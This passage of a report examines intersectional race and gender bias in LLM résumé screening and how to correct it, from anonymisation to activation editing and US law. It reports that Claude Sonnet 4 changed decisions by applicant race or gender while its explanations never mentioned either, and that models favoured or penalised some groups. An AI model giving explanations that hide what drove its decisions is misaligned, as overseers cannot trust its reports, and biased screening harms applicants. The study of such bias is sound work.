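*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a wider version of this problem, the "debiasing paradox", in which correcting for one attribute leaves an already marginalised subgroup worse off. In one of its examples, a correction based only on gender could disadvantage men with caregiving responsibilities.

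The algebra applies to corrections that add fixed amounts. If a change made the model respond half as strongly to every name, the interaction and the average gaps would both halve. Methods that change the model's input or internal workings therefore need separate tests.

### Four possible targets

A developer could aim for equal averages by race and by gender, equal averages for every combination, a better score for the worst-off group, or a score that stays the same when the identity signal changes. Applied to GPT-3.5's scores, they give these results:

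| Target | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averages by race and by gender | 0 | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0 | The whole interaction |
| Equal averages for every combination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Biases on individual résumés that cancel out |
| Worst-off group raised to the next lowest | 0 | 0 | +0.22 | +0.38 | Gaps between all the other groups |
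| Same score under every name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Inequality in the résumés themselves |

Raising the worst-off group's scores conflicts with equalising average scores by race. Bringing Black men's scores up to White men's changes the average race gap from −0.074 to +0.078. An auditor who compared only races would then find a bias of about the same size in favour of Black applicants, and might recommend undoing the correction.

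Names can affect individual applicants' scores even when every combination of race and gender has the same average. A Black woman's name could raise one résumé's score by 5 points and lower another's by 5, leaving the average unchanged. Testing each résumé with all four combinations of race and gender catches this. *HInter* (2025) changes one attribute of a person at a time and then two together, because some biases appear only when both change. A developer who started with a White man's résumé and changed only race or only gender would never see the Black woman's score.

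With real applicants, giving each group the same average score can conflict with giving identical résumés the same score. Suppose Black women's résumés would earn 66 points on average under any name and White men's 70, perhaps because of earlier discrimination. A model that ignores names would preserve the 4-point gap. Closing it would require giving the same résumé 4 more points under a Black woman's name than under a White man's.

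Audit experiments measure how a name changes a résumé's score, so the natural target for correcting that bias is the same score under every name. The racial gap within each gender and the difference between those gaps (the interaction) show whether a correction has worked on average for all four groups. If the résumés themselves are unequal, an employer has to look at recruitment and at the criteria the model applies.

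### Removing names

Even without a name, a résumé can reveal a candidate's ethnicity and gender to a model. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 versions of them. The versions differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. From languages alone, Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly but could not identify gender. With all four kinds of clue, it identified both almost perfectly.

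The 18 models also treated the groups differently. When the models scored résumés one at a time, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, by 0.79 to 1.15 places out of eight. When they compared each résumé with a version that lacked the clues, men ranked above women among Chinese and Caucasian applicants but below them among Indian and Malay applicants. This reversal suggests that gender and ethnicity interact, although ranks don't measure how strongly. Some clues, such as membership of a robotics club, may also have seemed relevant to the job.

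*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found much smaller effects on scores. It varied only the descriptions of interests and community activities in 620 Australian résumés and kept the stated language the same. Nine open models still identified the applicant's ethnic background about 76% of the time, but any common effect of that background on their scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. The stated language may explain part of the disagreement, because when Tan and colleagues varied only that in a separate check, all four models tested chose the Chinese version most often. *Beyond the Name* did not vary gender, so it can't show whether gender changes these effects.

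Schools are harder to leave off a résumé than hobbies. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. Two of four open models recommended interviews 7.6 percentage points more often for alumni of two historically Black colleges than for alumni of two mostly White universities. One of the Black colleges, Morehouse, is a men's college, so a single line can signal both race and gender.

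The wording of descriptions also matters. *Before a Human Reads the Name* separated the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of descriptions such as "decisive" and "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the salary gap between men and women, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Hiding the name, title and pronouns would therefore have left a substantial part of the gap. The researchers chose stereotyped descriptions and did not validate them with human raters, so real résumés may reveal less about gender.

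An employer can check whether redacted résumés still reveal gender and ethnicity. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) proposes training a simple classifier to predict both from résumés stripped of identifying details and gendered wording. For an intersectional audit, the classifier should predict the combination of gender and ethnicity, since clues about gender may be clearer in some ethnic groups than in others.

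### Instructions in the prompt

An employer can also tell the model to ignore race and gender, which takes almost no effort. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring. With short prompts, the average race gaps in four open models were no larger than 2 points. When they added an employer's name (Meta), job locations and text from its careers page, the gap under the same instructions grew to as much as 11.6 points in favour of Black applicants. In GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was between 6.6 and 8.9 points.

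Text about diversity on Meta's careers page did not explain the change, because the gaps remained after the researchers deleted it. Asking commercial models for brief reasoning removed most of the race gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only outstanding candidates.

The reasoning also did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. Given the same résumé under two names, it recommended Tamika Williams, partly for her experience and leadership, and rejected Todd Baker, partly because his background was mostly in government and the military.

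Other studies found that asking models for reasons does not reliably reduce bias. Tan and colleagues found that it slightly increased the average gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups, though some models improved. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, neither a request for reasons nor a statement about diversity and fairness consistently reduced gender bias. Requests for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. None of these studies measured how an instruction changes the interaction between race and gender.

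### Further training

Ordinary post-training changes several biases at once. Wang and colleagues found that it greatly strengthened models' preferences for women and Black applicants, but also made the penalty for disabled applicants about 2.5 times as large. The post-trained models selected Black applicants about 8% more often than White applicants, and disabled applicants about 6% less often than others. Because the effects were nearly additive, a Black disabled applicant would have gained almost nothing overall.

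The benefit also depended on what the résumé included. Post-training increased the reward for general skills more for women and Black applicants than for men and White applicants. But when a résumé omitted work experience, post-training introduced extra penalties for women and Black applicants. A model can therefore favor Black applicants on average without helping those who are just starting work.

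Training or editing a model to reduce bias on one attribute can worsen its results on others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four correction methods on ten small models, targeting race, gender, religion or profession each time. Its main score combines whether a model prefers sensible sentences to irrelevant ones with whether it prefers stereotypes to their opposites. The score for the targeted attribute improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, while scores for the other attributes fell significantly in 31.5%.

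Some of those falls reflect less coherent language rather than more bias. The most successful method, which edited the models' parameters, reduced the targeted stereotypes in 72.5% of runs, but one run also cut a model's coherence score by more than 20%. The test used stereotyped sentences instead of applications and did not examine combinations of race and gender.

A developer can instead include combined groups in the training goal. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, minimise

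ordinary training loss + η × I(A; B)

where A is a person's combination of attributes, B is the outcome and η sets the strength of the penalty. I(A; B) is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing A reveals about B and is zero when the two are independent. Take the program from the previous section that accepts every Black man and White woman and rejects everyone else. Race alone reveals nothing about the decision, and neither does gender, so a penalty on each would be zero. The combination reveals the decision completely, and the penalty on it is one bit, the largest possible for a yes-or-no outcome.

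The method reduced bias in census records and face photographs with modest losses of accuracy, but Monnier and colleagues did not test language models. Like subgroup fairness, mutual information gives small groups little weight. Zero mutual information means equal outcomes, which is not the same as equal treatment when applicants' qualifications differ.

Any single measure of unfairness across combined groups has another weakness as a training goal. Rahul and colleagues cite work by Kanubala and Valera, who found that such measures respond more to additive bias, meaning separate penalties for race and gender, than to the interaction between the two. Training could therefore improve the measure by reducing the separate penalties while leaving most of the interaction in place.

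### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and gender internally. At each layer, a language model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. They ran models on short artificial texts about people of different races and genders, and averaged the activations for each group. They rescaled the difference between the Black and White averages to length 1 to get a race direction u, and found a gender direction in the same way.

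The edit moves every activation v to the midpoint along each direction. For one direction, the formula is

v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction, and m is halfway between the two groups' average positions. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, v = (7, 1), and that u = (0.6, 0.8) and m = 2. Its position is 4.2 + 0.8 = 5, which is 3 above the midpoint. Subtracting 3u gives (5.2, −1.4), whose position is 2. Every applicant's activation ends up at 2 along this direction, and everything at right angles to it stays the same. The researchers made this change for both race and gender, at every layer and for every piece of text.

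They then tested the edited models on 111 real résumés from information technology. The table shows gaps in interview recommendations, in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. Positive numbers favour Black applicants or women:

| Model | Race gap, short prompt | Race gap, Meta details | Race gap after edit | Gender gap, Meta details | Gender gap after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
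| Gemma-2 27B | +0.5 | +2.1 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +0.2 | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.6 | +6.8 | +2.4 |

The edit also reduced race gaps in other settings. When the prompt included details about General Motors and an instruction to be highly selective, average race gaps fell from 2.5 to 5.7 points to 0.6 or less. When a college was the only clue to race, the largest average gap fell from 7.6 points to about 2. That result is encouraging because the race direction came from different texts with more explicit clues.

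But averages over four instructions can hide larger gaps. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. These gaps partly cancel, so its average gap is only 0.7 points.

The gaps also closed in different ways. In Mistral, the share of Black applicants recommended for interview fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, while the share of White applicants hardly changed, from 33.9% to 33.2%. In Gemma-3 12B, both shares rose to about 67%, from 58.6% for Black applicants and 48.3% for White applicants. This difference matters to applicants, but reporting only the gap would hide it. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B and by 0.1 to 1.1 points in the other three models.

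### Does the edit remove the interaction?

Karvonen and Marks published results by race and by gender but not for the four groups, and left intersectional bias to future work. Whether their edit removes an interaction depends on how the model produces it. Suppose a layer represents an applicant as

h = k + r × p + g × q + (r × g) × s

where r is +1 for Black and −1 for White applicants, g is +1 for women and −1 for men, and k, p, q and s are lists of numbers. The race direction comes from comparing all the Black examples with all the White ones. If each race has equal numbers of men and women, q and s cancel and only p remains. The gender direction likewise contains only q.

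Removing p and q leaves the last term, unless s lies along the same directions. Since r × g is +1 for White men and Black women and −1 for Black men and White women, the model can still tell the first pair from the second. The last row of the section's first table shows this pattern, with both average gaps at zero and the interaction intact.

A model might instead represent race and gender separately and combine them only in a later layer. Removing both representations at every layer would then remove the interaction too, because the model would have nothing left to combine. To cover both cases, a developer could also remove a third direction, calculated from the four groups' average activations in the same way that an interaction is calculated from their scores.

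*Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) builds a combined word vector for each intersectional identity before correcting it, because methods designed for one attribute do not easily extend to several.

Even three directions might not be enough, since a model can also store information in patterns that no single direction captures. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used several methods to push Llama-2-7B's activations from one gender towards the other. A newly trained classifier could identify the original gender 78.1% of the time in the untouched model, 99.3% after one common method, and 63.3% after the paper's own method. These figures do not carry over directly to Karvonen and Marks' edit, which moves everyone to a midpoint instead of changing a person's apparent gender. But they show that a change in a model's answers is poor evidence that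 the information has gone. For hiring, the decisive test is to compare the interaction between race and gender in the scores before and after the edit.

### The dispute over overcorrection

Many of the gaps that developers might now correct favour Black applicants and women. Gao and colleagues argue that this is no better than the older bias in favour of White applicants and men, because fair screening should treat people equally whatever their race or gender.

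The newer preference, when applied in screening, could offset discrimination at a later stage, since human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often. The same credentials may also indicate greater ability in someone who overcame more obstacles to earn them. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human evaluators make this inference, and they found a similar pattern in models. They leave open whether the models' inferences are accurate.

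The offsetting argument holds only if the preference is roughly the right size and reaches the right people. Mistral's gap of 11.6 points is more than five times the employers' average gap, and it nearly disappeared with a shorter prompt. Wang and colleagues note that human discrimination is concentrated in a minority of companies, whereas a model applies its preference at every company that uses it. The inference about ability has a similar weakness, because a name does not show which obstacles a particular applicant faced.

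"Overcorrection" is also ambiguous when racial bias differs by gender, because the same correction can be right for men and excessive for women. In GPT-3.5's results, adding 0.303 points to every Black applicant's score would bring Black men level with White men but put Black women 0.459 points ahead of White women.

### Legal limits in the United States

US law restricts some of these corrections. Section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Adding 0.074 points to every Black applicant's score appears to be exactly what the section prohibits, and a separate bonus for Black men would raise the same problem. The section refers to tests, so whether it covers a model's rating of a résumé is debatable, but Title VII's general ban on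 treating applicants differently by race or sex would still apply.

Choosing or retraining a model before use is legally easier to defend than changing its results afterwards, because of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam because White candidates had done better. An employer can discard results for that reason only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for the exam's unequal effects. But the Court also said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it.

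Two other rulings bear on the dispute over overcorrection. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer cannot defend a discriminatory screening step by later favouring the group it disadvantaged to balance the final result. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it held that members of a majority group do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination claim. A White man can therefore challenge a model's preference for Black women under the same standard as a Black woman challenging a preference for White men.

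According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminates against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true.

Hiding names fits these rules most easily, because it withholds race and sex from the decision. Activation editing also does not need to know anyone's group, and it applies the same operation to every applicant. A court might still ask how the developer used race and sex labels to build it. Developers can use those labels to measure all four groups in testing without using an applicant's own race or sex to set a score.
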